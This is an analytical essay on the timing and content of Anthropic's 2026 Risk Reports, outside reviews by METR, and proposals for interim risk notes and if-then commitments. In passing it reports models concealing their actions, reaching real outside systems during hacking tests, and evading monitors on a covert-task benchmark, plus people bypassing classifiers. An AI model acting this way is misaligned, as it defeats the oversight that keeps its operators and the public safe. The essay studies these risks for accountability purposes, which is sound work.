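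Anthropic had just missed a deadline, so it had an interest in a longer one, and it did not publish a comparison of rushed and unrushed tests. Its reasoning is still plausible, since a team that spends most of each quarter running tests has little time to improve them. Under the 2024 rules, a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with more efficient methods) could also trigger a new assessment before six months had passed.

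### The rules since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and stopped defining future safeguards by fixed safety levels. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but it doesn't have to publish a new one for each release. A report must cover every public model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. (Misalignment means a model acting in ways its developer or a reasonable person would object to.) For each model, Anthropic must describe the evidence about its abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

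In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy changes and lapses in its safeguards since the previous report. It must review its decisions to start using covered models internally between reports, and say whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. Without these requirements, Anthropic could publish each new assessment without saying whether the earlier ones were right.

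On July 8, 2026, Anthropic introduced a coverage date for its Risk Reports, the date up to which a report describes models and events. It can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to write thorough reports without adding very recent changes at short notice. A report may include newer information, but Anthropic does not promise that it is complete.

Because a report's coverage date can fall before its publication, a new model may wait longer than the interval between reports to appear in one. Suppose Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date, publishes the report for that date 30 days later, and publishes the next report six months after that. The model would first appear in a Risk Report about 213 days after its release. At Anthropic's median interval of 70 days between flagships, it would have three successors by then. With a report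 every three months, the longest wait would be about 121 days, enough time for one successor.

A model released between Risk Reports still has a system card, and Anthropic publishes an off-cycle update if it judges the model a significant advance. But a system card appears at release, so it cannot include evidence of how the public uses the model.

### What the August report covered

Anthropic dated the first report only by month. If it came out with the new policy on February 24, the second followed 171 days later, ten days before the six-month limit. The table shows when the reports came out relative to Anthropic's model releases, along with reviews of the reports by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

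| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | First Risk Report, focused mainly on Opus 4.6 |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview, for selected organizations |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 |
| May 8 | METR's review of part of the February report |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 |
| June 9 | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for selected organizations |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 |
| **July 15** | **Coverage date of the second Risk Report** |
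| Later in the summer | Opus 5 |
| **August 14** | **Publication of the second Risk Report** |
| September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| October 20 | METR's review of the August section on misalignment |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August section on automated research |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic released six models between the two reports and before the coverage date of July 15. Opus 5 came out after that date, so the August report did not have to cover it, even though anyone could use the model by the end of August. The misalignment section of the August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to offer Model 2 outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

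On September 10, 27 days after the Risk Report, Anthropic's threat report described the first published misuse case involving Opus 5, the application for research on orthopoxviruses. The next Risk Report is due by February 14, 2027, so a full reassessment that considers this case could come five months after it became public.

Mowshowitz wrote that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while". A month does matter more when flagship models are released 70 days apart, but the interval between reports adds far more to the longest wait than that month does.

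#### How the ratings changed

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated three catastrophic risks as very low: sabotage by AI models, automated research that speeds up technology dangerously, and the production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated a fourth, the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons, as low, with substantial uncertainty. In August, Anthropic rated all four as low.

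The three increases had different causes. Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment, previously called sabotage, after companies disclosed that models had misbehaved during hacking tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to allow for more uncertainty. It had become less confident about automated research because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Only the increase for known weapons came from a problem with safeguards against misuse.

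The unchanged rating for novel weapons is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the threshold for that risk in May. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models may therefore have become more helpful to such attackers between the two reports, even though the rating stayed the same.

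### The classifiers that were off for eleven months

In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic did not run those classifiers on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for use in training, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with modest resources.

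The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached reviewers. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises (in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers), and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

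#### How reassuring the search is

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. The search supports this, but how strongly depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. If Sonnet 5 catches nine in ten harmful conversations and three unrelated people each had one, the chance that it missed all three would be one in a thousand. If one careful person had all three and disguised them in the same way, the chance could be much closer to one in ten.

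The red-teaming transcripts are a weaker point. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Such a person's harmful requests would have looked like part of the job. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, and exactly one of the 378 came from an attacker, they had only an 8% chance of reading it.

Anthropic also found it reassuring that most of the conversations were short, since it thinks sustained help adds more risk than a single exchange. Mowshowitz agreed that sustained help probably adds more, but thought a single exchange could still help a lot if an attacker is stuck on one step. How much a short conversation helps depends on the attacker. A trained biologist with one specific problem might gain a lot, while a novice who needs help with every step would probably gain little.

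#### Correcting the February rating

Anthropic wrote the February report while the classifiers were still off, and did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed other, similar problems. This seems a better reason for raising the rating than the contractor conversations, in which it had found no clear misuse.

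Anthropic closed the gap in April, but readers of the February report did not learn that its rating was wrong until August 14, between 106 and 135 days later. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 all came out in the meantime. The policy allowed this delay, since Anthropic may generally report such lapses in the next Risk Report.

The August report described a second incident on the same platforms. Some contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers to block requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes. It reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The public learned about the incident at least 106 days later, after Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class.

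Restricting Mythos Preview to selected organizations had therefore not kept everyone else out. The incident also shows that scheduled reports can disclose more than a threat report. The September threat report found no misuse of the Mythos models other than distillation, but the Risk Report disclosed that some people had used one without permission.

### How outside review adds delay

The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one but had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed parts of both reports anyway.

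METR officially began reviewing the February report's section on automated research on March 6 and sent Anthropic a draft on April 14. It published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) on May 8, about ten weeks after the report. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in the meantime. A footnote limits the review's conclusions to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not apply to Mythos Preview, the model that most needed review.

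#### What METR found in the February report

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was a probability below 50%, which covers everything from almost no chance to nearly even odds.

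Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to ask what they meant. METR pointed out that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure here. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this statement, and wrote one review of the original report and another that assumed the correction.

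The delay also helped METR. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a risky field of research. Anthropic could not have had that evidence in February, when the model had been out for less than four weeks. A faster review would have relied more on the survey.

#### The reviews of the August report

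METR published its first review of the August report on October 20, which was 67 days after the report came out and 97 days after the report's coverage date. By then, Anthropic had released five newer models: Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as fairly light and based entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

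Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. An argument from limited ability has to be made again whenever a more capable model comes out, whereas a safeguard may work just as well on the next model.

The second review came out on November 5, four days before Fable 5.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automated research. Anthropic had said in August that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If METR's suspicion is correct, readers learned of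 a possible warning sign 113 days after July 15.

On the same day, METR published a more current assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes the company's position only weeks earlier. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not easily check those conclusions.

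#### Whether review has to be slow

METR (2026) worked faster on a narrower question, reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 within 29 days, before the next flagship came out. When the full review process applies, Anthropic's current policy asks reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report.

Reviewing a report before publication avoids giving readers an unchecked version, but it does not remove the delay. Anthropic published a trial of its risk reporting, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), together with METR's review on October 28, 2025. Most of the report's evidence went up only to August 20, when the draft went to the reviewers, although Anthropic made some later edits in response (Anthropic, 2025). Sonnet 4.5 came out in the 69 days between those dates.

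Preparing for a review can also turn up new evidence. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic did not know about the January incident when it rated the risk in its February report.

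METR's reviews of the two Risk Reports do not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons, which deal most directly with misuse by people. Its February review therefore had little chance of catching the classifier gap.

### Which misuse findings the reports use

The Risk Reports use evidence of misuse mainly to assess the risk from chemical and biological weapons. In the February report, the section on known weapons is the one that covers threat intelligence, rewards for reporting ways around safeguards, and a search for publicly known universal jailbreaks. Much of this evidence comes from testers rather than attackers. Mowshowitz noted that, in the August report, UK AISI appeared to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

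The February report also analyzed Sonnet 4 separately because it was the most capable Claude model without the stronger biological protections. This proved sensible, since the avian influenza researcher described earlier had used Sonnet 4. Anthropic discovered that case in May, at least six weeks before the coverage date of its second Risk Report, but the public did not learn of it until September.

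Most of the misuse Anthropic has found falls outside the four risks. Of the 36 case studies in the September threat report, only the five on biological research clearly fit any of them. The August Risk Report does discuss distillation, because a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

#### The missing category of hacking

Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still left hacking out of its core risks. He understood the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thought that in practice the company had to deal with it.

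Anthropic's policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Neither the 2025 espionage campaign nor the extortion campaign before it was nearly that severe. A short list of risks also leaves room to cover each in detail, and the August report was already 186 pages long. Anthropic assesses hacking elsewhere, in its system cards and a separate compliance framework.

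But between the two reports, concern about hacking led to the restriction of Mythos Preview and the US government's order against Fable 5. A reader who wants to know whether the risk from hacking has risen since February has to work it out from system cards and threat reports. Anthropic's threat reports have no fixed schedule, and they describe cases without rating the overall risk. If the Risk Reports covered hacking, Anthropic would have to rate that risk regularly and say when an earlier rating was wrong.

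### Whether the reports should come more often

A report every three months would have corrected the February rating sooner. Anthropic discovered the classifier gap in April, so a report in late May could have disclosed it before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic might not have finished searching the transcripts by then, since it used Sonnet 5 for the search and did not release that model until June 30. Readers would have known that the February rating was in doubt, but perhaps not whether anyone had exploited the gap.

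More frequent reports would leave less time to improve each one, and the August report shows signs of this pressure. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the section on misalignment for omissions and misleading claims. The model finished in 24 minutes and judged the section largely faithful, but it found one part too reassuring and thought a method for keeping certain data out of training had failed more often than the argument allowed for. Anthropic published the report anyway, calling the criticisms fair and saying these two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

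Repeating the same tests more often would also add little once models score too high for the tests to show further progress. Anthropic's August report included a newer test, CoBench, in which models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 solved 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%, so the test could still distinguish between the two. A three-month schedule might not leave enough time to build tests like this.

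Outside reviewers would also have trouble keeping up. METR's reviews of the August report took 67 and 83 days. If Anthropic published every 91 days, reviews at that pace would appear 8 to 24 days before the next report, too late to change much in it. With six months between reports, Anthropic would have more than three months to respond.

Anthropic can publish some findings without waiting for a full report. It could have disclosed the classifier gap, for example, in a few pages without reassessing every other risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described an effort to publish standalone reports on model behavior more often, in addition to system cards and Risk Reports.

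## Short risk updates between full reports

An interim risk note is a short, dated statement of how new evidence changes an existing risk assessment, which parts it leaves unchanged and what the developer is still investigating. Because it doesn't repeat the whole assessment, a developer could publish one within days. Anthropic could have published one about the classifier gap it found in April 2026 instead of waiting for the August Risk Report.

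A separate note would also have been easier to notice. According to The Next Web, most coverage of the August report led with the higher rating for misalignment, although the outlet considered the classifier gap the most serious disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described the report as covering catastrophic harms in one category and smaller hazards in another, but Anthropic treats all the risks it rated in it as potentially catastrophic.

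### When Anthropic must publish an off-cycle update

Anthropic's closest equivalent is the off-cycle update, a risk analysis of one model published outside the Risk Report schedule. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, requires an update in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. The second is when it finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analyzed. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish, counted from that finding rather than from when its staff start using the model.

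Version 3.3 changed the wording when it took effect on May 26. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic wrote only that the new version "refines our approach to off-cycle updates". The table compares the current rules with those in version 3.1, which Anthropic adopted in April.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Significantly more capable than any model in the latest Risk Report | Significantly more capable than all models whose catastrophic risks Anthropic has analyzed in any public document |
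| Internal model | Could pose significant risks beyond those of models in an earlier Risk Report | Could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all models analyzed in any public document |
| Required content | How the model changes the Risk Report's analysis | The model's relevant risks, such as how it changes earlier analyses |

Under the new wording, Anthropic can raise the threshold for the next update each time it publishes a system card for a stronger model. Opus 4.8 came out two days after version 3.3 took effect. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have compared it with the models in the February Risk Report, which focused mainly on Opus 4.6. The new rule added Mythos Preview to the comparison. Mythos Preview was probably stronger than Opus 4.8, so the release probably didn't require an update. Anthropic still discussed how Opus 4.8 affected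 the Risk Report, in sections starting on pages 28, 31 and 44 of the model's system card.

Because of the change, Anthropic no longer has to write a separate analysis of a model weaker than one it has already covered. But someone who has read only the latest Risk Report may now need to read several later documents to be up to date.

Both triggers depend on Anthropic having a new model that exceeds the earlier ones. Neither applies if a criminal finds a dangerous new use for Opus 4.6, however serious the case. New evidence could later convince Anthropic that an internal model is riskier than it thought, but that trigger covers misalignment and automated research, not misuse by people.

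Evidence of misuse may therefore appear first in a threat report. The avian influenza case involved only older models, so it did not trigger an off-cycle update, and the public first read about it in the threat report that Anthropic (2026) published in September. That told readers what the researcher had done, but an interim note could also have told them in May whether the case weakened anything in the February Risk Report. (Laws in the EU, California and New York separately require developers to report some serious incidents to the authorities.)

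### What Anthropic has published between reports

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out on April 7, the day the company announced Mythos Preview. It is much longer than an interim note, and its discussion of the model's relevant abilities begins on page 17. Its summary table is closer to the right format, listing the new evidence, the current safeguards and the improvements Anthropic still hoped to make. The evidence included rare cases in which earlier versions of the model had actively hidden what they were doing. Anthropic rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

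The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a good example of a release document that addresses a changed rating. Anthropic published it on September 1, 18 days after the August Risk Report raised the misalignment rating to low. Anthropic repeated the new rating and the reason for it in the card's summary, then went through the numbered claims behind the August assessment and stated how the new model affected them.

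The claim that needed the most discussion was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to do better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of this ability. On LinuxArena, which measures how often a model completes a hidden task without a monitor catching it, Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had also strengthened its monitoring since April by replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 as the monitor, so it compared each model's results against the monitor in use at the time. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time, whether or not it could reason at length before acting. Against the newer monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9% of the time with reasoning and 22% without it. Anthropic published these figures and concluded that its claim was not significantly weaker. That conclusion is debatable, because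 without reasoning the new model succeeded more often than the old one despite facing a stronger monitor.

Anthropic wrote that the evidence from its alignment tests was somewhat weaker than in August because its staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than Mythos 5. It considered the remaining claims unchanged and kept the overall rating at low.

These two pages contain most of what an interim note needs. But they begin on page 42 of a document with more than 200 pages, and they deal with misalignment rather than misuse. Their timing also depended on the release of Fable 5.1, so if Anthropic had released that model in December, readers would have waited until then for the same kind of update.

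The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) includes a dated list of corrections. On June 25, 16 days after the models came out, Anthropic changed the misalignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. A list like this could hold interim notes, but people who had already read the card would need to be told about new entries.

Dated notes would also help outside reviewers. METR wrote two reviews of the February Risk Report and promised a third if Anthropic's actual revision materially affected its opinions. With a numbered note listing each change, a reviewer could say which version of the evidence it had assessed.

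Anthropic can publish an update without a new model, as it did on August 31 with *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The post describes wider monitoring of AI agents inside the company and the precautions Anthropic had asked outside testers to adopt after the hacking-test incidents. Anthropic published it 17 days after the Risk Report, although neither trigger for an off-cycle update required it.

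### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose after release

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied what AI companies disclose when they change a model already in use. They define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users. For example, a company might adjust a classifier or rewrite the model's standing instructions while keeping the same model name.

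In a study published in August 2026, two researchers assessed nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. One scored the developers from public documents and ordinary API access, using archived pages where necessary, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. They also used four separate questions to assess seven companies that host other developers' models.

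The nine developers averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI had the most with 23, Anthropic had 20, Google had 18 and Meta had the fewest with 8.

| Practice | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents substantial new safety tests for major releases | 6 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
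| Names the exact model version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 |

OpenAI and Google were among the six that documented new safety tests for major releases. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, reported how the model's refusal rates and safety results differed from those of Gemini 3 Pro. xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. These updates are useful, but like Anthropic's, they came with a new model.

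OpenAI has sometimes explained a safety problem without waiting for a new model, as it did with the o4-mini update it withdrew. But the study does not identify a rule at OpenAI or Google DeepMind that requires a note when the company learns of new misuse.

Even with such a rule, readers might not know which version of a model a note was about. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers dated versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that the card does not link those names to the dated versions. Only Anthropic named an exact version that customers could use, and some of its results came from other versions.

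The study measures only what outsiders can check, so a low score does not mean a company acted improperly. It also covers changes to systems rather than new evidence about them, so a developer could get full marks while keeping a serious misuse case secret for a year.

Abraham and Bucknall's proposed remedy has the same limitation. They suggest three kinds of trigger:

- A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full reassessment.
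- A measurable drift in its behavior would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as a classifier would require a disclosure within a fixed time.

Under the last rule, Anthropic would have had to disclose the classifier it added to Fable 5 after the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. But if a developer discovered misuse and changed nothing, none of the three rules would apply. Interim notes therefore need a trigger based on evidence, such as a finding that contradicts or casts doubt on a published statement about a released model.

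### A sample note

The company, models and events in this example are invented.

> This invented example is ExampleCo's interim risk note 7, dated March 3, on the January 12 version of Sample-4. The note expires June 1. In February, ExampleCo closed 14 accounts that had used Sample-4 to write malware for attacks on hospital billing systems. The users got past the hacking classifier by splitting the work across accounts. In January, ExampleCo judged this method unlikely to succeed. It now considers the method likely to succeed, with moderate confidence because the evidence comes from one group. The ratings for biological misuse and for the model's hacking ability are unchanged. ExampleCo is still investigating whether the group breached any hospital and whether anyone misused Sample-3, which has the same classifier. It will describe the method by April 15, after updating the classifier.

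A hospital could use this note to check its billing systems, and a customer would know not to treat Sample-3 as a safer alternative. Neither would have to wait for ExampleCo to finish its investigation.

### Objections to interim notes

A note could warn the attackers it describes or show others a method that works. The operators of a banned account already know the developer has noticed them, so the warning matters most while investigators are still watching other accounts. The developer should delay the note then. If the developer has closed the accounts but not fixed the weakness, it can publish the changed assessment first and the method later, as in the sample.

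Anthropic's policy already has a similar rule for Risk Reports, which lets the company remove information that people could exploit to cause harm. It must disclose the removal and aim to give a brief reason. An interim note should also have a date for releasing the missing details, or the delay could become permanent. Until then, other developers would have less to search for unless they received the details privately.

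Early evidence can also be wrong or incomplete. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began its first search for hacking tests in which Claude had reached real systems. It found three incidents but missed one from January. A September 2 letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, still dated the earliest incident to April, based on Anthropic's reply to him.

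But waiting for a complete search would have kept the three known incidents secret for longer. It is better for the developer to state how confident it is, what it has searched and when it will next update the note. "We found three incidents in a first search and are checking further" is much less misleading than "there were three incidents". If the developer later finds a fourth, it should correct the original note and notify everyone who received it.

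The developer might also publish reassuring findings quickly and hold back embarrassing ones. Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. As long as interim notes are voluntary, nobody has to compare them with the company's internal findings, but the reviewer could do so if publishing them were one of those commitments.

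Finally, there could be so many notes that nobody reads them. Mowshowitz welcomed the August Risk Report but complained about having another 186 pages to read every so often, and the system cards add hundreds more. If Anthropic had written a note for each of the 36 case studies in its September threat report that weren't about distillation, it would have published about one every eight days. If each note stayed in force for 90 days, readers would have had about 12 to follow at any time.

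A stricter threshold would greatly reduce this. If only one case in six changed a published statement about risk, there would be about two current notes at a time. The other cases could wait for the next threat report. Keeping all current notes on one page, with the most serious first, would also help.

Expiry dates would keep that page short, but a note shouldn't disappear without explanation, because readers might assume the developer had solved the problem. When a note expires, the developer should renew it, withdraw it and give a reason, or move the finding into the next Risk Report. Since those reports can be six months apart, the developer may have to renew a 90-day note at least once.

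## Commitments fixed before release

A developer can use an interim risk note to tell outsiders what it has learned, but it still has to decide how to respond. It may have to decide just before a launch, when any restriction on the new model is expensive. A conditional commitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a stated action if a stated condition is met.

### How if-then commitments work

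Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky calls the ability a tripwire. In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests imagining someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and counting a chance above 10% as substantial.

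Nobody can test this directly, since the test would involve building weapons. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. A developer can therefore leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest the tripwire is near.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used the same logic. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse needed level 3 (ASL-3) protections, including security that criminals were unlikely to defeat and a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks. Anthropic promised to pause release and development if it could not meet such requirements in time. It later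 said the policy had pushed it to develop the biological classifiers it introduced in May 2025.

Committing in advance helps when evidence arrives late because the developer has already settled its response. A commitment doesn't make detection or investigation faster, but it removes the argument over what to do afterwards. It can also let a developer act sooner if it requires only a well-founded suspicion, not a finished investigation. The people who write the commitment also don't yet know which launch it will disrupt. Karnofsky adds that people who disagree about how soon a danger will appear can still agree on a commitment, because those who expect the danger late or never also expect the commitment to be little burden.

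He also warns that such commitments work poorly for some risks, especially harms that build up over many small incidents. Much of the misuse in the threat reports builds up this way. No single message in a romance scam would justify restricting a model, whereas a break-in at a government agency might.

### A promise Anthropic kept

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its policy had a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.5 scored just high enough on tests that Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, partly because none of the 18 employees it surveyed, including some of the model's heaviest users, thought the model could do the whole job.

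If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to argue that it was aligned or monitored well enough not to pose an unacceptable risk. To avoid a difficult decision about each later model, Anthropic promised in the Opus 4.5 system card to write a sabotage risk report for all future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. It dates its sabotage report to February 10, five days after the launch and 78 days after the promise. NDTV reported that the company announced the report the next day, writing that it was "delivering on that commitment". METR then reviewed both the original report and a revised version from March 3, providing an outside check on the content as well as the date.

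Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines whether Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models or distorting government decisions. It rates the risk as "very low but not negligible".

This promise was easy to keep because Anthropic could easily tell that Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5, and writing the report did not delay the launch. Keeping it is good evidence that Anthropic will do promised work on time, but weak evidence that it would withhold a profitable model because of an earlier promise.

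The report also did not settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's tests could no longer rule this out and that the company had relied on a staff survey to go ahead with the release. He thought the release was correct but the process was breaking down, though he considered every other company's process worse.

The wording of the promise also changed slightly. The Opus 4.6 system card first applied it to "all future models", and Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models" to match the original. Neither version included the word "clearly". The omission made no difference for Opus 4.6, but it could for a model only slightly better than Opus 4.5.

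The last section of the sabotage report lists events that would cast doubt on the report's conclusions. The report does not cover misuse, because it excludes harm in which people's deliberate actions play a central role, but the list is still a useful model for a promise about misuse. Some of the events are numerical thresholds, such as a new model scoring above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. Others are discoveries about existing systems, such as new weaknesses in Anthropic's security. But Anthropic did not promise to take a specific action by a set date if one of these events occurred.

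### What a promise about misuse would need

The table compares the Opus 4.5 promise with the decisions a developer would have to make when writing one about misuse.

| Element | Opus 4.5 promise | Decision for a misuse promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 | Which kinds of misuse count, and on what scale |
| Standard of proof | Anthropic's judgment | How sure investigators must be |
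| Deadline | None given | How many days, and counted from what |
| Action | Write a sabotage risk report | What to block, restrict or publish |
| Decision-maker | Not named | Who decides, and who can grant an exception |
| Effect on a successor | Applies to each qualifying successor | What a model already in preparation must pass before release |

The standard of proof should depend on how much harm would come from acting and from waiting. Suppose a restriction would do harm C, continued misuse would do harm H, and the restriction would prevent the misuse entirely. If p is the probability that the suspicion is correct, the developer should act when p × H > C, or p > C/H. If the misuse would do twice as much harm as the restriction, the threshold is 50%. If it would do ten times as much, the threshold is 10%. A brief, narrow restriction does less harm than a permanent one, so a developer can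 justify it with much less evidence.

The deadline should run from the first alert rather than the end of the investigation, so that a slow investigation doesn't postpone the action. The action has to be something engineers can do in that time, such as adding a classifier or limiting a feature to verified customers.

Who decides matters because the people who approve releases are usually also responsible for the company's revenue. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safety level Opus 4.5 needed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. A commitment on misuse could let investigators decide whether its condition has been met and leave the chief executive only the power to make a public exception.

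Here is a clause that ExampleCo, the invented company from the sample note, might adopt:

> If investigators think it at least 50% likely that one group used a released ExampleCo model to break into two or more organizations, ExampleCo will block the group's method on all its models or limit the abilities involved to verified customers within 14 days of the first alert. The head of investigations decides whether the condition holds. Only the chief executive can waive the action, and must publish the reason within 30 days. ExampleCo will not release another model until testers have tried the method on that model 200 times without success. Changes to this clause apply only to models released after the change.

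The 2025 espionage campaign shows how this would work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and released Sonnet 4.5 about 14 days later. Investigators were probably 50% sure well before the release, since they began warning victims within ten days of detection. Under ExampleCo's clause, Anthropic would have had to respond by about launch day and test the attackers' method on Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. When Anthropic published the case in November, outsiders would have known that Sonnet 4.5 had passed this test. As it was, they couldn't tell whether anyone had tried the method on the new model.

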